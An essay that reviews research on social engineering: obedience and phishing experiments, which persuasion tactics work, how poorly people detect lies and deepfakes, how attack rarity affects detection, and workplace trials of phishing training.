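Having colleagues present does not always stop people from following a mistaken order. In a 2020 study by Delaloye and others, also described by Simply Psychology, 48 hospital teams handled a simulated emergency with a child patient. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug, and exactly half the teams followed the order. This is better evidence than either telephone study, because the teams came from several hospitals and the researchers recorded what they did. The compliance rate was well below Hofling's 95 per cent, but still much too high.

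Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, which began in 1961, are more famous but less relevant. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in the next room electric shocks for wrong answers, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time. The man was an actor and felt nothing. In the first published version, 65 per cent of 40 volunteers went to the maximum of 450 volts. The figure fell to 47 per cent when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office, and to 40 per cent when the actor sat in the same room as the volunteer.

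The most damaging criticism came in 2012, when the Australian psychologist Gina Perry went through Milgram's records. She concluded that only about half of the volunteers fully believed the shocks were real, and that two-thirds of that half disobeyed. Milgram's defenders reply that more than twenty replications and variations have mostly supported him, although volunteers in those studies could have had the same suspicions. Even if Milgram was right, a social engineer usually needs far less obedience than he got. His volunteers thought they were hurting someone and often protested, whereas the target of a social engineer usually thinks the request is harmless.

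### Messages from friends

In April 2005 researchers at Indiana University phished their own students to measure how much knowing a person's friends helps an attacker. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) collected friendships from public social network pages and sent 487 students a message that seemed to come from a friend. Another 94 got the same message from an invented person with a university address. The link led to a page whose web address plainly did not belong to the university, and which asked for the student's university login. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid username and password, which their system checked without storing.

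The stranger's message fooled 15 of the 94 students, or 16 per cent, and the friend's message fooled 349 of the 487, or 72 per cent. The first figure is imprecise because the group was smaller (the researchers give a range of 9 to 23 per cent), but the gap is far too large to be chance. After logging in, students saw a notice saying the server was busy and to try again later. Some came back and entered their passwords more than 80 times.

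The researchers in the same project had also planned a third version, in which students would receive a message forwarded by a friend. Because of a programming error, students instead received a message under a friend's name that they themselves had supposedly written. Of 260 students, 139 (53 per cent) still gave their passwords. The researchers rightly did not treat this result as a test of their original idea, but the rate was more than three times that for the stranger's message, which suggests that a familiar name accounted for much of the compliance even when the rest of the message made no sense.

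Cialdini's liking principle explains these results, but so does the simpler possibility that the students' trust in their friends was reasonable enough and their mistake was about email. A message from a friend's address is ordinary evidence that the friend sent it, and many of the students didn't know how easily someone could fake one. The published version of *Social Phishing* reports that some were convinced the researchers had broken into their email accounts.

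The sample probably made the numbers higher than they would be elsewhere. All the students were between 18 and 24, and the researchers chose people who had put a lot of information about themselves online because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. Weaker signs of familiarity have a smaller effect. Bullée (2017), in *Experimental social engineering*, sent 593 employees of a Dutch university an email asking for personal details. 19.3 per cent complied when the email opened with a generic greeting, and 28.9 per cent complied when it opened with their name.

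### Office keys and phone calls

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Jan-Willem Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people playing the attacker visited 118 University of Twente employees in their offices and asked, from a script, for their office keys. Some of the employees, picked at random, had received a warning about social engineering beforehand. Of those who had not been warned, 62.5 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 37 per cent of those who had. The university reports that staff often gave the stranger their whole bunch of keys, including those for their house and car.

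Half of the visitors used authority to back up the request, but this made no significant difference. With about 60 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. Still, such a visit can work without a show of authority, since most of the unwarned staff gave up their keys and many of them had faced no such show.

Convenience may explain more. *Physical location of smart key activators* describes a version in which staff had to take their electronic keys to a device elsewhere in the building, and the visitor offered to make the trip for them. Of 116 employees, 58.6 per cent accepted. The totals in Bullée's thesis only make sense if this sample largely overlaps with the first, so the result shouldn't be counted as a second confirmation. But it helps to explain why so many people agreed. The stranger arrived with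 a problem and offered to solve it, and refusing meant being unfriendly and having to make the trip themselves.

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that copied a common phone fraud. Four students phoned 48 researchers at a university and told them that their computers were sending out spam. The caller said there was nothing to be ashamed of, mentioned having helped three other people that morning, and asked the target to download and run a program. Twelve of the 26 people who had received no warning did so. Of the 11 who had received a leaflet and a reminder card one week earlier, only one did. Of another 11 who had received them two weeks earlier, six did, a slightly higher proportion than in the unwarned group.

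This is the main evidence that the benefit of a warning fades with time, and it is thin. If three more people in the one-week group had complied, the apparent fading would nearly disappear. The researchers also counted anyone who could not remember the leaflet as unwarned. That moved the least attentive people out of the warned groups, so the comparison partly measures who pays attention to leaflets. Bullée's thesis covers 92 calls in all and gives a steadier estimate of a warning's effect, with 40 per cent of unwarned staff complying, compared with 17.2 per cent of warned staff.

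A warning therefore seems to do some good while people remember it. Bullée and Junger (2020), in *Social engineering*, pooled studies of such measures and found that the effective ones were fairly intensive and narrowly focused. Corporate phishing training may or may not meet that standard.

### The levers attackers use and the levers that work

*On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018), by Bullée and others, splits 74 successful attacks from four books by social engineers into their separate exchanges with the target. Authority appeared considerably more often than any of Cialdini's other principles of persuasion, although it made no difference in Bullée's own experiments.

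Jones, Armstrong and colleagues, in *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (2020), got a similar result from 86 real phone attacks that they found in articles and videos. Using a merged list of five principles, they found authority in 95.3 per cent of the attacks, social proof in 90.7 per cent and distraction in 89.5 per cent, but commitment, which they grouped with reciprocation, in only 25.6 per cent. These percentages are high partly because the researchers asked between five and nine questions about each principle and counted it as present if the answer to any of them was yes. For example, a caller who claimed to work for a reputable institution counted as using authority, so almost anyone posing as a bank did too. Callers rarely claimed authority over the target.

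That detail partly resolves the conflict. Most pretexts borrow the name of some institution, as Rifkin's did when he posed as Mike Hansen of the bank's international division. This kind of authority gets the target to listen. Extra rank may not add much once the target already finds the request plausible, which is closer to what Bullée tested. A tactic can also be popular without being effective. Social engineers choose their methods by habit and hearsay as well as by results, and their books leave out most of the calls that failed.

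A much larger experiment than Bullée's compared social proof, authority and scarcity as persuasion techniques. In October 2017, a multinational financial company sent more than 56,000 staff in 20 countries a simulated phishing email offering restaurant meals at a 95 per cent discount. It randomly assigned each person one of five versions. The social proof version said that over 100 colleagues had already used the offer, and 14.6 per cent of recipients clicked. The authority version came from a "Chief Officer" who expected staff to take part, and 12.0 per cent clicked. The scarcity version, which offered a limited number of places, drew the fewest clicks, at 7.8 per cent. The other two versions combined social proof with one of the other techniques, and neither did better than social proof alone.

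With about 11,000 people per version, those differences are real. But each lever was tested with only one email, so the differences may reflect the particular emails rather than the levers. It is odd for an executive to order staff to enjoy a cheap dinner, and a huge discount that may vanish within hours looks like ordinary spam. The social proof email also said that the discount ended the following week, so it didn't test social proof alone. The three levers might have ranked differently in emails about an overdue invoice.

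Other studies rank the tactics differently. Van der Kleij, van 't Hoff-de Goede and colleagues (2023), in *Social engineering and the disclosure of personal identifiable information*, surveyed about 2,400 members of the public and found that they revealed more personal data after a favour, but not after an appeal to authority. By contrast, Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, analysed 300 phishing samples and found that authority and liking predicted success, while scarcity, the most common tactic, did not. Williams and others studied nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 public servants and found that both authority and urgency made the messages more effective.

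No single ranking of the levers fits all of this evidence. Whether a lever works depends on whether it suits the request, and the lists are more useful for describing attacks than for predicting which will succeed. The most consistent result is that familiarity makes people more likely to comply, whether it comes from a friend's name, the target's own name or the behaviour of colleagues.

### What pressure does to judgement

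Many accounts of social engineering also say that the target was under pressure and could not think clearly. This combines several claims, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

Psychological research gives good support to the claim about haste. Stajano and Wilson nearly left time off their list because they thought it might be just a trick of the trade. They included it because research on decision-making shows that people short of time tend to stop comparing options and go by feeling or a quick rule. Evidence from actual attacks is mixed, since urgency worked on the public servants but the limited dinner offer failed. People probably find a demand with a penalty harder to ignore than a bargain that is about to expire.

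Haste also leaves less time to check a request, whether or not it impairs judgement. Checking a request through a second channel takes a few minutes, and Dr Smith was due in ten. Even a nurse who was thinking clearly would have had to choose between making that check and having the drug ready when he arrived.

The evidence that a heavy workload makes people more compliant is much weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The idea seems plausible, and Stajano and Wilson argue persuasively that most users care about the task in front of them and see security as an interruption. But when Violato and others (2022) gave some health students a heavier mental load during a simulated emergency, those students were more likely to challenge a senior doctor who was making a dangerous mistake, which the researchers had not expected. This was a single experiment with 59 students, 38 of whom spoke up,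 and it tested the courage to object more than the ability to spot a problem. Overload might well make people more blunt with their superiors and still make them worse at noticing a fake.

Fear of obstructing a superior is the best supported of these claims, at least where the superior is real. Simply Psychology cites two reviews. One combined interviews and similar research with 504 healthcare workers and found that hierarchy discourages people from speaking up. The other covered 48 studies in hospitals, aviation and other risky work, and counted 256 separate factors that affect whether people speak up. Most of this evidence is self-reported. The simulated emergencies add some evidence from behaviour, because teams were more likely to follow the wrong order when the senior doctor was more domineering, although this doesn't prove that the doctor's manner caused them to comply.

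It is less clear how much an impostor can exploit this fear. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80 per cent of 400 cadets followed a link in an email from a fictitious colonel. The test doesn't show whether they did so because of his rank, since the email was about their grades and there was no version from a sender without a rank. A nurse who refuses a doctor has to work with him the next day, whereas an employee who turns away an unknown visitor with an impressive title risks only brief awkwardness, unless the visitor is genuine.

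Small commitments can also lead people to comply with larger requests. Experiments since the 1960s, mostly with charity and survey requests, have generally found that people who agree to a small favour become somewhat more likely to grant a larger one. Milgram's 15-volt steps are the usual example, but he gave the same steps to everyone in the standard procedure, so his results can't show how much the steps contributed. In Jones and colleagues' phone attacks, commitment belonged to the rarest group of persuasion tactics, perhaps because a single call leaves little time to build on an earlier promise. Commitment ought to matter more in a long attack like the one on XZ Utils, in which Lasse Collin gave up control gradually, but nobody has tested this in a two-year experiment.

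### Situation and character

Most people expect character to decide who complies, and they expect that they would refuse. In a summary for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullée reports a survey in which 3 per cent of Dutch academics said they would give a stranger their office key and none said they would install software for an unknown caller. In his experiments, 59 per cent of people who had not been warned handed over their key and 40 per cent installed the software. When Hofling described his telephone call to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse. The gap between predicted and actual behaviour is too wide to dismiss, although the comparisons are imperfect because the people surveyed were not the people tested and were not being rushed.

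Learning how often people comply does not seem to change how people expect to behave themselves. In 2025 Mazzocco and others asked 414 adults to predict how people would behave in Milgram's experiment. Participants expected less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. Half of them were told the real figure of 65 per cent first, but this did not significantly change their predictions about themselves. The Indiana students responded in much the same way afterwards. Their discussion page collected 440 posts in three days. None of the writers admitted falling for the message, though several wrote on behalf of friends who had.

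Changes in the situation produced the largest effects in these experiments. Replacing a stranger's name with a friend's raised the success rate at Indiana from 16 to 72 per cent. Compliance fell from 95 per cent at Hofling's hospital to 11 per cent at Rank and Jacobson's. Personal traits had smaller effects or none. At Indiana, 77 per cent of women and 65 per cent of men fell for the message sent in a friend's name, but Bullée found no effect of sex or age in any of his three kinds of attack, and men and women at the financial company clicked equally often.

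The traits that did matter were mostly learned. Staff in their first year at the financial company clicked more than others, and non-managers clicked more than managers. At Twente, people with less than four years' service were more vulnerable to the phishing email. In the survey by van der Kleij and colleagues, those who knew more about information security gave away less. New staff don't yet know what a normal message from their employer looks like, so what looks like an individual weakness partly reflects how long someone has worked there.

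The situation affects compliance more than age, sex or job title does, but the evidence doesn't support the popular conclusion that anyone will do anything under the right conditions. Hardly any of these studies measured character traits such as stubbornness or conscientiousness, and in nearly all of them a good number of people refused the same request that others granted. In Bullée's study, more than a third of the people who hadn't been warned kept their keys. According to JoVE, a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass found that nurses who refused doctors' orders felt more personally responsible for the outcome than those who complied. This sense of responsibility could be a trait, but an organisation could also encourage it, for instance by making clear that whoever carries out an instruction has to answer for it.

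The experiments also share some limits. Several used students or university staff, who work in open buildings where helping a stranger is normal, and some of the groups were tiny. Little was at stake in most of the requests. A clerk wiring $10 million might be more careful than a Twente lecturer with an office key, or might handle so many large sums that they stop seeming large. Ethics committees won't let researchers test this with a real theft. Each experiment also ended after one conversation or a few days of email, so the research provides a good deal of evidence about short attacks and almost none about what people will grant to a colleague who has been helpful for two years.

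## How well can people tell when they are being deceived?

Most of the nurses, students and office workers in the compliance experiments never suspected a trick. Psychologists have also tested people who know they will hear some lies and only have to say which statements are false. These people have a large advantage over the clerk who took Stanley Rifkin's call, yet they do little better than chance.

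### Judging a stranger's word

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the source of the standard figure, pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 people and found that they told lies from truths with 54 per cent accuracy on average. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because half the statements were lies in nearly all the experiments. In a typical experiment, about 40 students judged 16 short statements by strangers, usually on video, and had no way to check what they were told.

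That average combines two different results. People correctly accepted 61 per cent of the true statements but caught only 47 per cent of the lies. Bond and DePaulo argue that the ability to tell lies from truth is still worth something, because the effect is larger than most of those that social psychologists study, but it is too weak to give a bank much protection.

Accuracy also hardly varies between groups. The best of 292 groups averaged 73 per cent, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60, and the extreme results came mostly from small samples, as one would expect from chance. Bond and DePaulo suggest that many lies are undetectable to someone judging on the spot without help.

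Professionals are no better than other people at detecting lies. The pooled studies included 2,842 police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies. In the 19 studies where professionals and other people judged the same statements, their accuracy did not differ significantly. Across the wider set of studies, professionals were a little more suspicious, accepting 52 per cent of statements as true, compared with 56 per cent for everyone else.

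Lies are hard to detect because liars and truth-tellers behave almost alike, so even the best signs are weak. A popular explanation is that people look for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting or avoiding eye contact. People do say they look for these, but Hartwig and Bond (2011) found in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* that in practice they rely mostly on the more informative signs. The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks that a few very bad liars account for most of the four points above chance. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he adds that some people come across as honest and others don't, and that for most of them this has nothing to do with whether they are lying.

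Bond and DePaulo also found that people who saw a speaker without hearing anything judged correctly 50.5 per cent of the time, and that written transcripts worked about as well as recordings with sound, so seeing a face seems to add very little. Lies were somewhat harder to catch when the liar had time to prepare, as an attacker with a pretext does. People believed 65 per cent of what they heard from someone they were talking to, compared with about 56 per cent when they watched that person talk to somebody else.

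### Why people believe by default

People outside the laboratory are not told in advance that half of the next 16 statements will be lies, and Levine argues that this changes the task completely. His truth-default theory holds that people normally accept what they hear without considering that it might be false, until something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a claim that contradicts known facts, or a warning from somebody else.

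Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives an example from his own field. Psychologists often have an assistant pose as another volunteer in an experiment. The real volunteers almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero rather than 54 per cent.

Believing by default is usually sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine says he first saw people's readiness to believe as lazy thinking but later changed his mind, because communication could not work without it.

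Levine and Hee Sun Park expressed part of this argument as a formula. A person's overall accuracy is their accuracy on truths times the share of statements that are true, plus their accuracy on lies times the share that are lies. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, this gives 54 per cent when half the statements are lies and about 61 per cent when one in a hundred is. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments that varied the share of lies. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts. But if one statement in a hundred is a lie, someone who believes everything scores 99 per cent and catches no lies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a person guards against rare deception.

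The theory's main critic, the psychologist Chris Street, agrees in *ALIED* (Street, 2015) that people tend to believe what they are told, but sees this as an informed guess rather than a fixed default. He argues that when a statement offers no good evidence either way, people rely on what they know about the situation. In most situations that leads them to believe, but police officers, who expect suspects to lie, lean towards disbelief. Street also cites experiments in which people who expected lies judged statements false as quickly and easily as others judged them true, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that makes belief the starting point. Levine replies that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his data.

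Street also complains that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that makes a person suspicious counts as a trigger after the fact, it is hard to see what result could prove the theory wrong. This seems a fair criticism of the theory as an explanation, but the observation that unprompted people rarely think of deception does not depend on the theory.

Both theories predict that a finance clerk who has handled thousands of genuine invoices will believe the next one, but they may differ on the remedy. On Street's account, convincing staff that a certain kind of request is often fraudulent should help, whereas on Levine's, that knowledge does nothing unless something brings it to mind when the request arrives.

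### Hits, false alarms and rare attacks

Three terms from the study of detection help explain why rare attacks get through. The hit rate is the share of malicious messages that a reader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages they flag. The threshold is how suspicious a message has to look before the reader flags it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a reader can catch more attacks by becoming more suspicious without getting any better at telling malicious messages from harmless ones.

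Bond and DePaulo found that the average judge correctly identified 47 per cent of lies but also mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies. Groups that caught more lies generally also rejected more truths, so they differed mainly in how readily they judged a statement to be a lie and much less in their skill at telling lies from truths. In Levine's experiments, suspicion likewise helped people catch lies but made them misjudge more truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

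Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, found that distrust made people worse at judging both lies and truths, partly because it led them to rely on false signs of lying. Levine objects that those signs are mostly useless rather than reliably misleading, so relying on them could not push people's accuracy far below chance. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defended the original result. Levine's objection is persuasive because hundreds of earlier results conflict with such a large effect, but neither side found that general distrust makes people better judges.

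Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is malicious, and that a careful reader flags 90 per cent of the malicious messages and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, the reader flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged messages, or 1.8 per cent, are malicious.

In general, if p is the share of messages that are malicious, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged messages that are malicious is

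p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, most flagged messages are false alarms. Raising the hit rate from 90 to 100 per cent would increase the share of flagged messages that are malicious only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent. This imaginary reader is far better than the people in the lie detection experiments. At their rates, about one flagged message in 830 would be malicious, which is hardly better than choosing messages at random.

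A reader who gets 100 messages a day would flag about five harmless ones every day and catch a real attack roughly once every eleven days. If each check takes five minutes, that is nearly five hours of checking for each attack caught. The reader also sees the harm from a false alarm right away, perhaps a delayed payment or an annoyed colleague, but may never hear about an attack that got through, so almost everything they learn from experience encourages them to flag less.

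The table shows what happens if the reader flags only the most suspicious messages. It uses the usual simplification that the apparent suspiciousness of harmless and malicious messages follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Per 100,000 messages | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 43% |
| Messages flagged | 5,085 | 143 |
| Share of flagged messages that are malicious | 1.8% | 30% |
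| Attacks missed | 10 | 57 |

The flags are now worth checking, but the reader misses more than half the attacks. The reader is equally skilled in both columns.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested how the rarity of email attacks affects their success in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate, even after adjusting for their smaller number. Each person at that rate faced only three attacks, so the results are weak evidence about any individual, but the pattern held across the groups.

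When a better spam filter lets fewer attacks through, the person using it becomes more likely to miss each remaining attack than when attacks were common. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox. The filter is still worth having, since a person who misses half of three attacks is safer than one who misses a tenth of sixty. Sawyer and Hancock also point out that someone could create this effect deliberately by keeping attacks rare until people stop looking for them.

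### Divided attention

Most people read email while doing something else. *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in which people judged emails while holding information in memory. According to LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025), some participants had to remember eight digits and others two. Those with more to remember were less accurate. A short reminder that some messages might be phishing improved detection and reduced the effect of the memory task.

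Parker (2025), in the university press release *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, writes that the study had nearly 1,000 participants and that their accuracy plummeted. In the paper's abstract, Lu and colleagues say only that a heavier memory load impairs accuracy. Two of the authors' universities also give conflicting accounts of how people respond to threatening messages. Parker writes that threats made people more careful even without a reminder, while a co-author quoted by Binghamton University calls threatening messages the hardest to detect. Both accounts say that reminders help most with messages that promise a reward.

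Reminders are easier to justify than the claims about threats, and they fit Levine's theory, since a reminder is a trigger. But someone who sees the same banner above every email for a year may stop reading it, and two online experiments can't show whether that would happen. The participants also knew that their task was to judge emails, so the experiments probably understate how much a busy employee misses when nobody has asked them to do so.

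### How experts notice phishing

Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing messages they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first tried to make sense of each email as an ordinary message and work out how it related to the rest of their lives, and as they did, they noticed small things that seemed off. At some point a feature of the message, usually a link with a request to do something, made them think of phishing. Only then did they look for technical evidence, such as where the link really led, before deleting or reporting the message.

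The experts used their technical knowledge only after they began to suspect phishing, so an expert who never became suspicious would not check the link. The interviews covered only phishing attempts that the experts had caught, so they can't show how often experts fail to suspect anything. The experts were also recalling old decisions, and may have made them sound more orderly than they were.

People can notice that an email is odd without suspecting phishing. In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), Wash reports that almost everyone he talked to had noticed several problems with a fake email and felt uneasy about it. But real emails are often strange too, and people are used to explaining the strangeness away. Those who did think of phishing were good at investigating it, mostly by contacting the sender or asking someone for help. *How Non-Experts Try to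 Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, by Nthala and Wash, describes four ways in which non-experts reach a decision. Each draws on different knowledge, so a single checklist is unlikely to suit all four.

It is less clear how much expertise protects people at work. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, reviewed 82 papers and found some evidence that technical knowledge helps people tell phishing from genuine messages. Studies disagreed about whether age and sex matter, though most found no difference. More than half the papers reported too little data for Baki and Verma to combine their results.

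Much of this research also asks people to sort messages, which prompts experts to be suspicious when nothing at work would. *Phishing in the Wild* avoided that problem by sending each of 153 employees of a national laboratory one of four phishing emails during working hours, without warning. Employees' reported suspicion of the email and distress about their work both predicted whether they fell for it. But they answered the questions afterwards, and people who have just learned that an email was fake may remember being more suspicious than they were.

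Knowing their job may protect people at least as well as knowing about computers, which would fit the higher click rate among new staff at the financial company. But job knowledge is narrow, so an accountant who would spot a strange invoice at once may not know what a genuine request from the IT department looks like.

### Cloned voices, faked video and AI text

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested whether people still have good reason to trust a familiar voice. Listeners judged that a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

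People are no better at detecting other kinds of fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers. Average accuracy was 62 per cent for audio, 57 per cent for video, 53 per cent for images and 52 per cent for text. The studies varied so much that none of these averages was clearly above chance. The tools for making fakes have improved since those studies, so accuracy is probably lower now.

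For phishing text, Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages* describes a test with 300 messages in which people could not tell which ones AI had written. A program trained on the same messages scored 88.7 per cent, so the two kinds of message differed in ways that people did not notice. Paubox sells email security and has an interest in results that show people doing badly, though it acknowledges that this result comes from one set of messages and one AI model.

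For text, however, spotting AI may be the wrong goal, because the reader needs to know whether the request is genuine. Many honest colleagues use AI to write their emails, and a criminal can still write one by hand. Writing style is no longer much help in telling whether a request is genuine. Clumsy spelling used to be a useful trigger, and now that it has disappeared, readers have lost one of the small oddities that started Wash's experts thinking.

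A voice or face is different because people use it to identify who is speaking. The Arup employee suspected the email, then relaxed when he saw what looked like his colleagues on a video call. People in laboratory studies know that some of the clips are fake, but he had no such warning. His suspicion of the email made the call more convincing, because he thought the call had resolved his doubts.

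In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends his theory to text from AI systems, starting with students who used references that an AI had made up. He argues that people do not think about whether such text is true unless a trigger prompts them to. Looking up the references would have taken the students minutes and worked far better than studying the prose for signs of invention.

### What a reviewer can be expected to catch

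People also discover most lies in ordinary life by checking facts. When researchers ask people how they found out about a lie, most say that evidence, another person or a confession exposed it, often weeks or months later. Nuria Sanchez reports that several later studies have repeated this result. Andres Freund likewise found the XZ backdoor by investigating a login that took half a second too long, not by judging Jia Tan's sincerity.

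Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore a person's manner. They should learn about the case first, then ask questions whose answers they can check. Checking is essential because his earlier experiments found that hearing someone answer questions makes observers more likely to believe them, but no more accurate. A reviewer who asks a colleague they suspect for an explanation and accepts a fluent answer without checking it may be more likely to be deceived than if they had not asked.

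An organisation can reasonably ask a reviewer to check a particular claim against records the sender doesn't control, if the reviewer has the time and knows the work well enough to recognise what is odd. Expecting the same person to pick one well-made fake out of thousands of harmless messages by its tone is unreasonable. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant mostly lowers their threshold for suspicion, and false alarms will soon raise it again.

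Giving the reviewer less to read would help more. Suppose a rule sends the reviewer only requests to change bank details or grant new access, and 1 in 20 of those is malicious. With the same hit and false alarm rates, the careful reader from the earlier example would be right about nearly half the messages they flag, instead of fewer than 2 per cent. The rule would miss any attack that doesn't look like one of those requests, and most of Jia Tan's contributions didn't. For the few requests that could do the most damage, the reviewer can check through a second channel every time, even when nothing seems wrong.

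## Does training help people resist?

Most large organisations train their staff to recognise attacks, usually with an annual awareness course and embedded training. The course is mandatory for staff and typically consists of online videos and quizzes about phishing and similar risks. In the University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training*, the computer scientist Grant Ho says that insurers and regulators often require such a course. In embedded training, the organisation sends staff simulated phishing messages, and only those who click the link see a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it next time.

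### Why early studies looked promising

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and others proposed embedded training in 2007, on the theory that people learn best by doing a task and getting feedback right after a mistake. Laboratory studies seemed to support this. Trained volunteers got better at identifying phishing emails and remembered the lesson for at least several days. Awareness courses also looked effective, because people scored higher on security quizzes after taking one.

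*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) explains why such results may not carry over to the workplace. The volunteers had set time aside for the training, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on it, whereas an employee who lands on a teaching page is in the middle of something else. Quiz scores also fell back to their old level after four or five months, or after one month in one study. Some early workplace studies found that failure rates fell over time, but they had no untrained comparison group, so easier lures could have caused the fall.

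The volunteers in the laboratory tests were also told to look for phishing, so unlike Wash's experts, who were reading their own inboxes, they did not have to become suspicious on their own.

### Trials in the workplace

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails at random times, and a random half saw a teaching page if they fell for one. This half clicked more often than the other, on roughly 6.1 per cent of emails compared with 5.2 per cent (3,593 clicks compared with 3,087). They also took more actions that cause real damage, such as entering a password (2,730 times compared with 2,155).

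A specialist firm had designed the page according to the usual guidelines, so poor materials are not an obvious explanation. Another possible explanation is that the page made people feel protected, perhaps because some thought it had stopped a real attack. In a questionnaire at the end of the trial, 43 per cent of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people approached gave complete answers, so this is little more than a reasonable guess. Reading the page was also optional, so the trial can't show what compulsory training would have done.

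The trial by Ho and colleagues was larger and had a slightly better result. It covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups. Four saw different versions of a teaching page when they failed, and the control group saw only an error message. Trained staff were 9.5 per cent less likely to fail than the control group, and their average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower.

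The choice of lure affected failure rates far more than the training did. Across the trial's ten lures, failure rates ranged from 1.8 per cent for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8 per cent for one about a change in holiday policy. An organisation that sent the holiday email first and the password email later could therefore report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing.

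By the end of the trial, 56 per cent of staff had fallen for at least one phishing email, up from 10 per cent after the first month. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* presents this as more employees falling for the emails as time went on, but the figure is cumulative, so it cannot go down. Staff received between seven and eight emails each on average and fell for just under 13 per cent of them. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for an email, about 64 per cent would have done so at least once. The actual figure is not far below that, so the failures were not confined to a few careless employees.

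Ho and colleagues also looked at the hospital's annual course. Staff took it at different times of year, so in any month some had just finished it and others were overdue. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to whether they failed. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so this comparison would miss a benefit that lasted all year without fading. Such a benefit seems unlikely, given how quickly quiz scores fall.

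### Teaching or reminding?

Teaching pages do so little partly because most people don't read them. At the hospital group, more than half of visits to a page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the material only 24 per cent of the time.

If hardly anyone reads the lesson, any benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to each of 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees saw a teaching page when they entered their login details. Others saw no page but got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed.

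| Among people who failed at least once | Control group | Teaching page | Warning email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on all three emails | 15.0% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Entered login details all three times | 7.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The page and the warning email were about equally good at stopping people from entering their details again, but the warning email was better at stopping them from clicking. The lowest row of the table covers only ten people in the control group, one in the teaching group and two in the warning group.

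The researchers conclude that embedded training works as a reminder. But the warning email also contained a threat and involved the employee's manager, and no group received a plain reminder. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the teaching content adds little than that a reminder alone would be enough.

The researchers also interviewed 25 of the employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Most of those who kept failing knew the usual signs of phishing but had not been paying attention. One blamed the number of emails and said, "You just click: Next, next, next". Another reported being certain that both emails were bad but opening them anyway. More teaching is unlikely to help people like these. Employees who had to take training after a second failure did no better than similar employees who did not, although that comparison involved only about 60 people.

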